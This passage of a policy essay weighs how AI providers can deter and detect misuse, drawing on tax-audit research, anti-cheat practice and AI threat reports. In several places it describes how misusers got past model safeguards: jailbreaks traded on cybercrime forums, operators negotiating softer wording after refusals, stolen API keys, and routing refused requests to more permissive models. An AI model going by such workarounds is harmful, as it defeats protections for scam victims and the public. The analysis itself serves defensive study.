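This case is weak evidence against enforcement reports, because the idea about em dashes came from general online discussion. OpenAI's summary links the change to that discussion, though a later passage says the scammers may have been reacting to earlier disruptions. The scammers also made the request to ChatGPT itself, so they were more likely trying to fool their targets or other platforms than OpenAI.

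A Russian influence operation called Stop News provides closer evidence. After Meta and OpenAI published reports on it, the French agency VIGINUM found that the operation's use of AI-generated images had "fallen drastically". But the companies had also disrupted the operation, so it may have made fewer images because it lost access. It later returned to ChatGPT, mainly for text, and apparently made videos with other companies' tools. Even if the reports caused the change, they may have prevented some misuse as well as removing a clue for investigators.

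### When secrecy deters

Secrecy can also deter people, depending on how strong enforcement is and how much they gain by breaking the rules. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares students preparing for an exam to speeding drivers. The police can tell drivers where they are or keep their locations secret.

Suppose a driver gains $30 from speeding on any mile of a 100-mile road, the fine is $200, and the police can watch 10 miles. If the police keep their positions secret, the expected fine is 10% of $200, or $20 a mile, so drivers speed everywhere. Announcing the positions works better, because drivers then slow down on those 10 miles, though they still speed on the other 90.

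Now suppose the police can watch 20 miles. If they keep the locations secret, the expected fine rises to $40, and nobody speeds anywhere. Announcing the locations would prevent speeding only on those 20 miles, so secrecy works better.

In Becker's model, p is the probability of punishment, s is the penalty, and b is the benefit of breaking the rule. Keeping enforcement locations secret deters violations everywhere if p × s exceeds b. If b is between p × s and s, concentrating enforcement and announcing where it is works better. If b exceeds s, even certain punishment fails to deter. Lazear reached a similar conclusion about exams. Students who find learning hard need to know exactly what the test requires, while a vaguer standard works better for students who learn more easily.

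In the earlier example of a $20 replacement account and a 2% detection rate, secret enforcement deters only breaches worth less than 40 cents. A provider that caught nearly all misuse of one kind, and said so publicly, could deter breaches of that kind worth up to almost $20. Neither approach would deter a scam network that makes thousands of dollars a day. The economic case for secrecy against determined misusers therefore has to depend on catching them.

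Secret enforcement can be better than announced enforcement once catches are counted. If 100 drivers are spread along a road, one per mile, and hidden police watch 10 of those miles, they catch 10 drivers and deter none. If the police announce their positions, they deter those 10 drivers instead of catching them. The two policies are equally good if a catch stops only one offence, but secrecy is better if each catch also exposes accomplices or permanently removes a repeat offender.

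Ederer and colleagues studied secrecy about what counts, rather than about where enforcement happens. The idea dates back at least to 1830, when the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they did not know which part the exam would cover.

In one model, an employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks, but only the worker knows which is easier. If the worker knows the pay rates in advance, they concentrate too heavily on the easier task. The employer can respond by choosing at random between two pay formulas, each favouring a different task, and revealing the choice only after the work is done.

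For example, one task might pay $10 a unit and the other $2, with each equally likely to be the better paid. Ten units of effort on a single task would earn either $100 or $20. Five units on each would earn $60 for certain, which is also the average from working on only one task. A worker who dislikes risk will therefore tend to split the effort, while one who is indifferent to risk will stick to the easier task.

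This secrecy means the employer has to pay workers more to accept the risk. Ederer and colleagues show that a transparent scheme is better if workers have no private information or are not risk-averse enough, or if the employer has little need for balanced effort.

AI users have private information, since they know their own purposes. A business that depends on Claude may follow all the rules carefully if it does not know which signals Anthropic checks, but a misuser with spare accounts has less reason to. Hidden criteria may therefore most affect the customers who cause the least harm, and could even deter some of them from permitted work. Klyman warns that scrupulous enforcement can limit beneficial uses and make it harder for researchers to use the models.

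### The secret tax-audit formula

The IRS has long relied on this kind of secrecy. It scores individual tax returns with a formula called the discriminant function, or DIF, to help choose returns where an audit is likely to find errors. It developed the formula from the results of random audits.

The *2021 U.S. Code* (Justia, 2021) lets the government withhold its standards for selecting tax returns, and the data behind them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would "seriously impair" tax enforcement. The IRS Chief Counsel's office advised that the agency could also withhold an individual DIF score from the other side in a lawsuit (IRS, 2019).

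The IRS is much more open about its results than about DIF, the formula it uses to help select returns for audit. *Tax Administration* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, cites an IRS estimate that individuals failed to pay about $100 billion of the income tax they owed for 1992. It also describes DIF in general terms. Congress had raised concerns about how the IRS selected returns, and outside bodies can investigate such concerns without publishing the formula. In 2019, for example, TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, reviewed one IRS division's selection methods, focusing on DIF. An AI provider could similarly let an independent auditor examine its classifiers in confidence.

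The IRS example shows that an agency can keep its methods secret while remaining accountable, but it doesn't show that the secrecy improves compliance. The law requires the Secretary's judgement, but not a comparison of how taxpayers behave when they know the formula and when they don't. Taxpayers also get too little feedback to work out the formula, whereas AI users get some feedback with every request.

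### Why game companies delay bans

People who cheat in online games also get rapid feedback, and some companies deliberately slow it down. Chavez explains in *Vanguard x VALORANT* that Riot's anti-cheat system often recognises a cheater immediately but waits before banning the account. If it banned cheaters at once, the developers of cheating software could quickly work out what had given the cheaters away, so the delay keeps Riot's detection methods useful for longer.

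The wait before a ban is usually short. In Riot's game League of Legends, cheaters used to play more than 45 games before being banned. That figure fell below 10 after Riot introduced a new anti-cheat system. */dev: Vanguard x LoL Retrospective* (2024) describes most of the remaining delay as deliberate. In Valorant, a shooting game, the median cheater completed six games before being banned in 2024. HotHardware's *How Valve Set A Trap* attributes banning in groups mainly to convenience, so companies that do it are not always trying to hide their methods.

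Secrecy alone does not protect a method for long. Cheat developers usually update their software within a few days of a mass ban, according to *Identify As A Human Does* (2024), a paper on detecting cheats in shooting games. When Riot stopped releasing updates over a holiday break, cheaters took advantage even though its methods were still secret, and the share of ranked Valorant games with a cheater briefly reached 10% in Brazil. The worldwide share fell below 1% after Riot resumed work.

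Some methods may depend less on secrecy. *Identify As A Human Does* presents HAWK, a system that looks for signs of cheating in how people play, whatever software they use. Its performance held up on data collected before and after a mass ban. But the cheaters were trying to avoid the game's official anti-cheat system, not HAWK, so the test does not show how well HAWK would work once cheaters knew about it.

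Delayed bans also leave other players facing known cheaters. That may create more cheaters, since *Cheating in online gaming spreads through observation and victimization* (2020) found that cheating can pass from player to player. AI users seldom see one another's conversations, so misuse is less likely to spread this way, but the harm to victims can be much worse. Riot decided to restore the ranking points that players lose to cheaters, but an AI provider cannot give scam victims their savings back.

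A provider can reduce this harm by intervening at once and postponing only the ban. The video game Rocket League (2026) cancels a match when its system detects a violation, but still bans bots in waves. An AI provider could refuse a dangerous request and leave the account open while it investigates. The refusal would give the user some information, but perhaps not enough to make them leave. The user who asked for help against Japan's prime minister kept using ChatGPT after the model refused.

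### Publishing results but not methods

A provider can use quiet detection and still tell users that it enforces its rules. Valve, which runs the Steam game store, tells developers to warn customers that an anti-cheat system exists and to explain bans clearly. Riot says its anti-cheat system operates in "near-complete opacity", yet the company publishes ban totals and error rates. In 2024 it reported that one in 200 ranked League of Legends games included a cheater, and that fewer than one in 10,000 bans were mistakes. Those figures cover only the cheaters and errors that Riot has identified, so they don't replace an outside review.

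A company can also reveal a detection method after it has served its purpose. In 2023 Valve secretly added data to its game Dota 2 that only cheating software would read, then banned more than 40,000 accounts that had read it. According to PC Gamer's *Valve lured 40,000 Dota cheaters into a trap*, the company then described the trap because it wanted "to make this example visible". This gave Valve the benefit of secrecy while it collected evidence and of publicity afterward. AI providers could do the same with methods they no longer need, but not with signals they still rely on.

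It is harder to publish the results of individual cases without revealing methods. A convincing account of a ban has to describe what the misuser did, and anyone who reads about the Chinese status reports can guess how OpenAI learned so much. Detailed statistics could also reveal which kinds of misuse a provider struggles to find.

Appeals create a more serious conflict. Riot reverses 4% of its Valorant cheating bans because someone had stolen the account. An innocent user needs to know the reason for a ban to challenge it, but the same explanation could teach a guilty user what to change. A provider can name the rule it believes the user broke and have a different person review the evidence, without revealing the signal that triggered the flag. This protects the detection method, but an innocent user still can't answer some of the evidence.

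Too much secrecy can also make people who misuse AI harder to catch. OpenAI credits a public report by Anthropic with helping it link an influence operation to one it had disrupted the year before. Companies can exchange technical details privately, as OpenAI does with industry partners, but independent researchers may not see those exchanges. Such researchers helped correct OpenAI's assessment of the Stop News operation by showing that its supposed partnerships with British websites were probably fictional.

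## The case for making misuse harder in the first place

The arguments for publicity and for secrecy both assume that people are able to break the rules, and differ over whether to deter them or catch them. A provider can also make the rules harder to break. If people's ability to break the rules matters more than their fear of punishment, both arguments overstate the importance of punishment.

### Income the tax office already knows about

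*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analysed an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

Danish employers and banks report wages and interest directly to the tax authority, which is called third-party reporting. An earlier version of the paper, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, gives an evasion rate of 0.3% for income that third parties reported and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported 95% of all income. Of every 1,000 kroner earned, people therefore hid about 3 of the 950 that the authority already knew about and about 18 of the other 50. The 5% of income that only taxpayers reported accounted for roughly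 87% of the evasion.

An audit finds little unreported income in an ordinary employee's wages because a computer can spot a mismatch between the salary they declare and their employer's report. Detection is therefore nearly certain for wages, as Sandmo pointed out, but much less likely for a builder who takes cash.

The threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income, and the effect was larger when the letter stated a higher chance of an audit. They had no significant effect on income that third parties reported, where people had little room to cheat.

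The researchers randomised the audits and letters but not the kinds of income, and self-employed people may differ from employees in other ways. Differences in character alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold, though. A more serious difficulty is that Danish employees can still try to understate their wages. They just can't get away with it, so Becker would describe third-party reporting as deterrence with near-certain detection. The Danish results show that a good source of information can achieve much more than a threatening letter, but they do not show that punishment is unnecessary.

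Partial information can also move the cheating elsewhere. In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's tax authority sent almost 8,000 notices telling companies that the revenue on their tax returns did not match what third parties had reported. Companies could declare the missing revenue and cancel it out by claiming higher costs, which the authority found harder to check. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal concluded in *Dodging the Taxman* that third-party reporting alone was unlikely to help low-income countries raise much more revenue, though it could become more useful as it covered more transactions.

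### What a barrier changes

AI providers can act before a breach succeeds. A model can refuse a request, and a filter can block an answer before the user sees it. Providers can also require proof of identity or offer their most capable models only to organisations they have approved.

Barriers like these add a cost that does not depend on getting caught. If k is the effort of getting around the barrier, a person breaks the rule only if

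b > p × s + k

In the earlier example, a 2% chance of losing a $20 account deterred only breaches worth less than 40 cents. Suppose getting past the model's refusals also takes an hour, which the misuser values at $10. A breach must now be worth at least $10.40 to be worthwhile, so somebody who would gain $5 gives up. The provider would have to catch 52% of forbidden requests to achieve the same with bans alone. The barrier also works on people who have never heard of the provider's enforcement or do not believe in it.

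The advantage shrinks if a misuser can reuse the same workaround. Spread over 100 requests, the hour costs 10 cents per request, and the threshold falls to 50 cents. If the provider closes the gap after five requests, the hour costs $2 per request and the threshold is $2.40. How quickly a provider repairs its safeguards can therefore matter as much as their initial strength.

### What cybercriminals tell one another

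If safeguards make misuse harder, misusers should complain about them. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for such complaints in a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They searched for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (having a model write software from plain-language instructions), and kept the 97,895 matching threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025.

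The researchers first sorted the threads with a topic model, a program that groups similar texts. It produced 122 topics, and they identified 11 as about AI. None of the 11 attracted more than 100 new threads in any month. These counts are rough, since the program could not assign 43.7% of the threads from a set of boards devoted to AI to any topic.

The researchers based their main conclusions on close reading. Two of them analysed 3,203 threads: 300 chosen at random, 300 spread across the topics and 2,603 that a language model had picked out as relevant to AI-assisted coding. One of them also read more than 20,000 other discussions. The random threads were essential because the language model's selection made forum members' talk about coding with AI look much more common than it was.

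Forum members had some early success at jailbreaking, or getting a model to ignore its restrictions. After late 2024 they grew frustrated because working methods had become hard to find and usually lasted a week or less. Some members turned to models they could run themselves, but these were slower and generally much less capable. Hughes and colleagues concluded that safeguards add enough cost and effort to limit large-scale misuse, even when individuals can get around them fairly easily.

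In 2023, one member of the forums charged $1 for an AI-generated nude image of a real person, or $75 for 90 of them. The existence of this market suggests that many customers could not easily make the images themselves. Paying $1 is a low barrier, but a higher one than users faced in early 2026, when Grok, the chatbot on X, generated sexualised images of real people with very few restrictions. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking forum prices over time to measure how well safeguards work. Providers could use this measure without relying on their own count of detected breaches.

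AI mostly helped people who could already program, by saving them time on routine tasks. Beginners gained little, partly because they could not recognise or fix the model's mistakes and partly because ready-made criminal tools were already available to them. The most common uses were schemes that earn very little per attempt, such as filling websites with generated articles to collect advertising money. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new software vulnerability.

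Forum members also tried chatbots advertised as having no restrictions, and the researchers saw no significant evidence that these helped beginners either. This makes it harder to credit safeguards. Cybercriminals may have had little use for the models of the time, but the unrestricted products were also poor substitutes for the best models. The apparent developers of one product admitted that it ran on GPT-J 6B, a small, freely available model, and that a jailbroken ChatGPT might do better. The forum evidence therefore cannot show what beginners would have done with a leading model that refused nothing.

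Safeguards on users' requests also don't prevent some kinds of manipulation, because they don't require asking the chatbot for anything forbidden. According to the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, cybercriminal communities have had some success in manipulating the output of mainstream chatbots. In forum threads, people described promoting their brands on sites such as Reddit so that chatbots would mention them.

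### What the forums miss

The study covers forums that anyone can join, so it provides little evidence about invitation-only groups, organised crime or states. People who make money from a new method may also prefer to keep it secret. Hughes and colleagues reply that a real breakthrough would normally produce a trade in tools and guides, and they found hardly any. That argument is reasonable for criminals who sell to strangers, but it doesn't extend to intelligence agencies, which have no reason to advertise.

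Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which covers a period beginning just as the forum data end, describes much more capable misuse. One French-speaking activist, working alone, targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. The activist also used tens of millions of stolen records to build a search engine that exposed people affiliated with a political movement. A group in China had Claude look for flaws in security products around the clock, and one of the group's automated projects found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

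Anthropic's conclusion that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers" seems to contradict the forum study. But Anthropic chose its most notable cases, while Hughes and colleagues sampled ordinary conversation among people who are mostly not very skilled. Models also improved between the two periods. Some of the attackers Anthropic described also had relevant training. Two members of the Chinese group were studying at a university's school of computing, and one had been an intern at a security company. Their success fits the finding that AI helps skilled people most, although skilled people can now do far more damage than the forum study suggests.

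The difference matters to providers because the two groups face the same barriers with very different resources. An hour of extra work may stop a beginner who would gain $5, but it will not stop a criminal gang that hopes to extort more than a million dollars. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that safeguards cannot deter motivated attackers.

### When barriers limit the damage

Barriers can limit what even determined misusers gain. In May 2026, Anthropic discovered a researcher outside the US who was using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the company's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so all the exchanges took place on its weakest class of models. Anthropic estimates that Claude provided mainly clerical help. The researcher could still use Claude, but the filters greatly reduced the benefit of doing so.

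Restricted access may have had a similar effect. Anthropic released Claude Fable with stricter filters and does not offer the Mythos models to the general public. Only one misuse case in its report involved either family, an attempt to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers. Another attacker tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. This evidence is encouraging but incomplete, because Anthropic can report only the misuse it finds, and a model with fewer users would have fewer misusers even if the restrictions did nothing.

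A barrier can also help a provider detect misuse, if the provider investigates what it blocks. One of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators followed up on the blocked request and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models.

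The same case shows how a refusal can push misuse to other providers. The platform's developer changed the service so that more permissive models from other companies handled the requests Claude would refuse. How much a refusal protects therefore depends partly on the least cautious provider with a comparable model. A misuser left with a much weaker model still loses something, as the bird flu researcher did, but if the alternative is just as good, the refusal only changes which company supplies the answer.

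Some misusers scale down their requests when refused. A Turkish company built a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, and when Claude refused parts of the work, the operator negotiated softer wording and carried on. In the Central African Republic, a Russian propagandist asked Claude for help naming real people as militants, which could have led the security forces to act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist switched to claims from anonymous sources. The refusal did not end the campaign, but it may have protected those people.

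### Requests that give nothing away

The parallel with tax is weakest when a request looks harmless. A Russian buyer used Claude to look up suppliers, ask for quotations and draft purchasing documents. Together, these tasks helped to get around European trade controls, but Anthropic described them as "individually mundane". A model that refused such requests would be useless to purchasing departments.

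An operator can also hide the harm from the model. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 characters on its dating apps while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks, the characters talked with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service, and no single conversation revealed how the studio deceived its customers or made money from them. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled.

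No third party tells an AI provider what users intend, so a user's purpose is more like the builder's cash income than the employee's salary. The Danish figures suggest how unreliable unverified statements can be. More accurate filters cannot fully solve this problem, because two people can send identical requests for opposite reasons.

The difficulty is especially clear in biology. Anthropic describes two researchers who used Claude in projects on toxins that could lead to medicines or to poisons. Anthropic's filter let most of the work through by design, because it was meant to keep novices from making known biological weapons. The company decided that it could safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. These would rely on information about the account and the user's institution, and on enough stored data to spot misuse later.

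Checking with an institution comes closer to third-party reporting, but it works only if the institution is independent and honest. The bird flu researcher worked at a credible institution, and some of the other biology projects had state support. A laboratory could truthfully confirm that such a person worked there, but that wouldn't make the research any safer. A state laboratory might also lie about the purpose of the research if its government wanted the dangerous results.

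Identity checks also cannot show a provider who is using a stolen API key, the credential that lets a customer's software use a model. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, so even careful checks on who owned the accounts would have verified only the victims of the theft. Identity checks can still help make bans last.

### Who else the barriers stop

Unlike a ban, which affects only people the provider accuses of something, a barrier affects everyone who wants to do what it blocks. If 100 of every million biology requests come from people who would misuse the answers, a filter that stops 90% of those requests and wrongly stops 1% of the others will block 90 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. A refusal usually harms a lawful user much less than losing an account would, but there can be a great many refusals.

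Broader barriers can exclude an even larger amount of harmless work. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity it linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had dangerous uses. Blocking those institutions completely would therefore stop mainly harmless research, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage the few dangerous projects could do.

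Barriers that shut out people with legitimate work also create customers for resellers. The developer of the platform for life scientists added the switch to other models because refusals annoyed its academic users. Another reseller's account carried tens of thousands of messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers in a few days. Shared accounts make it harder for a provider to tell users apart, so a barrier meant to keep out a few dangerous people can hide them among many others.

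A trusted-access programme can restore access for some of those lawful users. A large hospital or university can probably handle the paperwork, and its staff can show who employs them. An independent researcher or a small company may have an equally good reason to use the model but nobody to vouch for them. A programme that accepts only well-known institutions will still exclude these users, however honest they are.

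## Whether being caught changes later behaviour

No barrier stops every breach, so a provider has to decide what to do about the people it catches. If visible enforcement works, people should break fewer rules after a warning, but if misusers mostly adapt, as advocates of quiet detection assume, they will only learn to hide better. Tax authorities can test which happens, because most of the people they audit have to file another return the following year.

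### Why selection has to be random

Tax authorities usually audit returns that look suspicious, for example because the deductions are unusually large. But an ordinary year often follows an unusual one, so these taxpayers' deductions tend to fall afterwards even without an audit.

Comparing people's behaviour before and after an audit can overstate the audit's effect. In *Does perceived risk of future audits explain the behavioral effects of tax enforcement?*, Kotsadam, Løyland and colleagues (2021) studied about 15,000 Norwegian taxpayers whom a risk model had rated most likely to have claimed too much. The tax authority audited a randomly chosen third of them, wrote to another third and gave the rest only its routine checks. In a year, average self-reported deductions fell from about 68,000 kroner to 35,000 in the group with routine checks, and from about 67,000 to 25,000 in the audited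 group. The audits' real effect was therefore a reduction of about 10,000 kroner, although deductions in the audited group fell by more than 41,000.

An AI provider could easily make the same mistake. If it warns the accounts with the most flags this month, those accounts will probably have fewer flags next month whether or not anyone reads the warnings.

When tax authorities choose whom to audit at random, the audited and unaudited groups differ only by chance in everything except the audit, so comparing their later behaviour can be used to estimate the audit's effect. But researchers can't randomly assign taxpayers to be honest or dishonest, so findings about how each kind responds need further assumptions. Random audits also reach many people the authority would never have suspected, and those it would suspect may react differently.

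Long follow-ups are also hard to arrange, because an authority has to leave some people unaudited for years. In the Norwegian experiment, the tax authority's lawyers insisted on equal treatment, so it audited the other two groups the next year. This left the researchers with only one later tax return to compare (Kotsadam, Løyland and colleagues, 2024, *Comparing compliance effects and costs of hard and soft tax enforcement*).

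### Who improves after an audit

Britain's tax authority, HMRC, runs both random and targeted audits. Advani, Elming and Shaw (2019), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, studied more than 53,000 income tax returns that HMRC had selected at random for the tax years 1998/99 to 2008/09. The returns came from people whose tax is hard to deduct at source, such as landlords, company directors and the self-employed. In an average year, such a person had a 0.04% chance of a random audit and a 2.8% chance of a targeted one. HMRC did not tell them which kind they faced. The US tax authority tells people when it has chosen them at random, so Americans may learn less from an audit about their risk of another.

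HMRC never audited about a third of the returns it had selected. If inspectors had skipped the hardest cases, a comparison that used only the completed audits would have been biased. The researchers therefore compared everyone HMRC had selected with people it could have selected, then scaled up the difference to allow for the missing audits.

Inspectors found underpaid tax in 36% of the audits, and the average audit raised £826. Over the next five years, the average audited person reported another £1,230 in tax, about 1.5 times what the audit itself raised. The effect peaked in the second year and had almost disappeared by the eighth. It built up slowly partly because the average audit ended 14 months after the taxpayer had filed the return, and by then most people had already filed the next one. Advani and colleagues note that DeBacker and colleagues found nearly the same five-year ratio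 for random audits in the US. Boning and colleagues reported a higher US ratio of 3.2, but over 14 years.

All of the improvement came from people whose returns contained errors. Four years later, the audit still made them 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to report more tax than they had before it. They responded whether or not HMRC had fined them. People with correct returns did not change what they reported.

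The results for these separate groups are less certain than the overall result, because nobody knows which unaudited taxpayers had made errors. The researchers therefore compared taxpayers HMRC had audited earlier with those it audited later and whose returns contained errors.

In *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?*, Hebous, Jia and colleagues (2020) studied Norwegian tax audits that carried almost no punishment. The audits covered a single line on the tax form, "other deductions", for 2009 to 2011. The tax authority randomly audited roughly one in ten people who claimed between 5,000 and 50,000 kroner on that line. The researchers compared 3,476 audited people with 26,775 others.

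About 36% of audited taxpayers could not justify their claims. They had to pay the missing tax, but the authority fined fewer than 1% of everyone it audited. The people with unjustified claims reduced their deductions by 12% in the following year, and the effect was still 5% in the fifth. The published version of *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?* reports that the improvement lasted six years. Across everyone audited, the effect is statistically clear only in the first year. The finding that it lasted therefore depends on assuming that, without an audit, people with valid and invalid claims would have followed the same trend as the unaudited group.

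People with valid claims did not noticeably change their behaviour. But some had already sent in their documents and never learned that anyone had checked them, so the result is weak evidence about how people react to being cleared.

Neither the British nor the Norwegian study could separate honest mistakes from cheating. Christiansen (2024), in *Tax Audits*, tried to, using more than 17,000 random audits of self-employed Danes between 2006 and 2017. Danish auditors record how serious they think an error is, and Christiansen used their notes to divide people into intentional and unintentional offenders. Over five years, the unintentional group paid additional tax worth 340% of what the audits had corrected. The intentional group showed little or no lasting improvement.

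The auditors may have misjudged some people's intentions, especially if they took a large error as a sign of dishonesty. The 340% figure also makes the unintentional group look better than it should if their original errors were small. Neither problem easily explains why the people auditors thought were dishonest hardly changed, which is the more important result for anyone trying to deter deliberate misuse.

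Other evidence suggests that people whom an authority suspects can still improve. *The deterrence effect of real-world operational tax audits on self-employed taxpayers* (Mazzolini, Pagani and Santoro, 2021) compared Italians who had gone through ordinary, targeted audits with similar people who had not. The audited people reported more income afterwards, and the increase lasted. *How Do Firms Respond to Risk-based Tax Audits?* (Harju, Kotakorpi and colleagues, 2024) made a similar comparison for companies in Finland. Audited companies immediately reported over 10% more profit, and their profits stayed higher for the next five years, according to the Finnish research institute VATT.

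Matching suspects with people who look similar on paper cannot rule out differences that only the tax office noticed. The Norwegian experiment with 15,000 taxpayers is more convincing because it audited a random selection of people already under suspicion. The audits led to corrections for 65% of them, and their self-reported deductions the next year were 29% lower than in the group with routine checks. This is compatible with the Danish result, since a risk model can flag people who are badly confused as well as those who cheat.

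### When audits backfire

An audit can also make people feel safe from another one. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers in the First World War who sheltered in craters because they thought a shell was unlikely to land in the same place twice. If an authority audits 1% of taxpayers at random every year, someone it audited last year still faces a 1% risk this year, but may start to cheat if they think the risk has fallen.

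People cleared by an audit may be particularly likely to comply less afterwards, but the evidence is mixed. *Tax compliance after an audit* (Kasper and Rablen, 2023) reviews two studies, one American and one British, in which cleared taxpayers later complied less. The American study used targeted audits of the self-employed. The British one compared cleared people with a random group of both honest and dishonest taxpayers, so the difference may have come from the comparison group. Advani and colleagues found no decline when they analysed a larger set of the same British data and compared cleared people with others who would be cleared later. Mazzolini and colleagues found no increase in compliance among Italians who ended up with no extra income to declare, including those against whom the tax agency had made and then withdrawn a mistaken claim.

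People might comply less after an audit that finds nothing wrong. Someone who cheated has learned that the auditors missed it, while an honest person may resent the inconvenience or decide that they have been too cautious about which deductions to claim. Researchers cannot tell from tax returns alone which of these happened.

The kind of audit seems to matter too. In *Do Tax Audits Have a Dynamic Impact?*, Kotsogiannis, Salvadori and colleagues (2021) studied company audits that began in Rwanda in 2015. In a full audit, officials met the company in person and went through its accounts and transactions across several taxes. In a narrow audit, the kind used about 60% of the time, they usually worked from their desks and examined a single issue, such as a refund claim.

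After a full audit, companies reported 28.5% more taxable income. After a narrow one, they reported no significant change in the first year but 23.5% less from the second year on. The tax they owed rose by 24.6% after a full audit and fell by 9.5% from the second year after a narrow one.

Kotsogiannis and colleagues explain the difference with a model of how companies revise their beliefs. Suppose a company starts out thinking that it has a chance m of getting caught, and that what it sees during the audit points to a chance of x. Its new belief is

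(1 − w)m + wx

where w, a number between 0 and 1, is higher when the audit is more informative than what the company knew before. A company that expects a 30% chance of getting caught, and then watches officials overlook its hidden income, might conclude that the true chance is closer to 10%. If it gives equal weight to its old belief and the new evidence, its estimate falls to 20%. If a full audit pointed to a 60% chance instead, the estimate would rise to 45%.

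The Rwandan authority chose companies by risk score, so those given full audits may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not see. But evidence from the US is consistent with the Rwandan results. Beer and colleagues found that face-to-face audits generally increased later compliance strongly, while postal audits sometimes reduced it. An earlier American study by Erard and colleagues, which Kotsogiannis and colleagues summarise, found that people reported 6% to 15% less tax over the two years after a postal audit.

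Random audits can also fail to improve later compliance. Kotsogiannis and colleagues describe a national programme of random value-added tax audits in Pakistan, studied by Best and colleagues, in which officials uncovered a great deal of evasion but companies did not comply any better afterwards. Auditors told Best and colleagues that they concentrated on mechanical violations of the law. Such audits can raise money without changing what a company thinks the authority can find.

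Some narrow audits do improve later behaviour. The Norwegian audits that reduced deductions by 29% were desk audits that checked only deductions. The results from Norway and Rwanda may differ because the researchers in Norway measured the item that officials had just checked, whereas those in Rwanda measured a company's whole taxable income, including the parts nobody had examined. Hebous and colleagues also found that audits of "other deductions" had no visible effect on reported income. A narrow check can apparently improve behaviour on the point it covers while leaving other behaviour unchanged or making it worse.

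### Fear, knowledge or a better-informed tax office

People might comply better after a tax audit because they think another one is more likely, because they have learned the rules, or because the tax office now knows too much about them. These explanations have different implications for an AI provider.

Kotsadam and colleagues tested the first by telephone. About a year after the audits and letters, interviewers asked 1,121 of the taxpayers how likely the authority was to check their next return, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average answer in the group with routine checks was 3.94, and an audit raised it by only 0.22. The researchers concluded that this was far too little to explain a 29% drop in deductions. But the question covered only the chance of a check, and an audit may also make people more afraid of what a check would find.

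The letters in the same experiment provide better evidence that people learned something. The authority asked recipients to recheck their deductions and told them that six in ten people in their situation made mistakes. It reminded them that it could ask for documents, but did not threaten an audit. About 11% reopened their returns and reduced their claims, or roughly one in six of those who had probably made a mistake. The following year, the letter group claimed 3,900 kroner (11%) less than the group with routine checks. The letter did not measurably change how likely people thought they were to be checked.

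In the 2024 version of the study, an audit costs about five times as much as a letter and has about five times the effect on deductions. An authority with a fixed budget would therefore get similar value from either.

Advani and colleagues favour the third explanation, that an audit improves the tax office's information. Once inspectors know the size of somebody's pension, they can easily spot a lower figure the following year. But a plumber's profits may really have fallen, so last year's audit soon becomes less useful as a guide. The British data fit this explanation. Six years after its peak, the effect on reported pension income was still 80% as large, whereas the effects on self-employment income and dividends had almost vanished within three years.

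Pensioners and plumbers differ in other ways, so the researchers also looked at people who had two kinds of income. The effect faded faster for the less stable kind in eight of ten comparisons. If there were no real pattern, eight or more would come out that way about 5.5% of the time. A general fear of audits should fade at the same speed for all of a person's income, so it does not explain the difference.

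However, the British results could also be explained by taxpayers learning the rules. A pensioner who learns how to report a pension can do the same thing every year, while a plumber keeps facing new questions about what counts as a business expense. The results are strong evidence that fear is not the only cause, but they do not show whether the taxpayer or the tax office had learned more.

Resentment at being caught would lead people to cheat more. Some researchers think that people who have paid a fine also cheat more to try to win the money back, which they call loss repair. In tax records, loss repair is difficult to distinguish from the bomb-crater effect, where people believe another audit is unlikely so soon after the last one, because both lead people to report less income after an audit. Laboratory experiments can separate the two by asking participants how likely they think another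 audit is.

Kasper and Rablen ran such an experiment in Vienna in 2022 with 273 people. In each round, participants received an income, chose how much of it to declare, and paid 25% tax on that amount. If an audit caught them hiding income, they paid double the tax on the hidden amount. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups with different audit rules and also paid them for accurate estimates of the audit risk.

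| Audit rule | Change in share of income declared after an audit | Same, corrected for people who could move in only one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Known risk of 10% for everyone | −13.2 points | +7.3 points |
| Unknown risk between 5% and 15% | −2.8 points | +13.8 points |
| The 10% who declare least face an audit | +19.2 points | No significant difference |

Participants who were told the risk of an audit lowered their estimate of it by 4.3 percentage points after being audited, even though the researchers reminded them of the true figure in every round. This is direct evidence of the bomb-crater effect, and it suggests that loss repair alone does not explain the fall in compliance.

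The mistaken belief probably does not account for the whole fall in compliance. Hiding 100 units of income gains a participant 20 units on average when the risk is 10%, and about 22 when it is 5.7%. This small increase gives participants little reason to start cheating.

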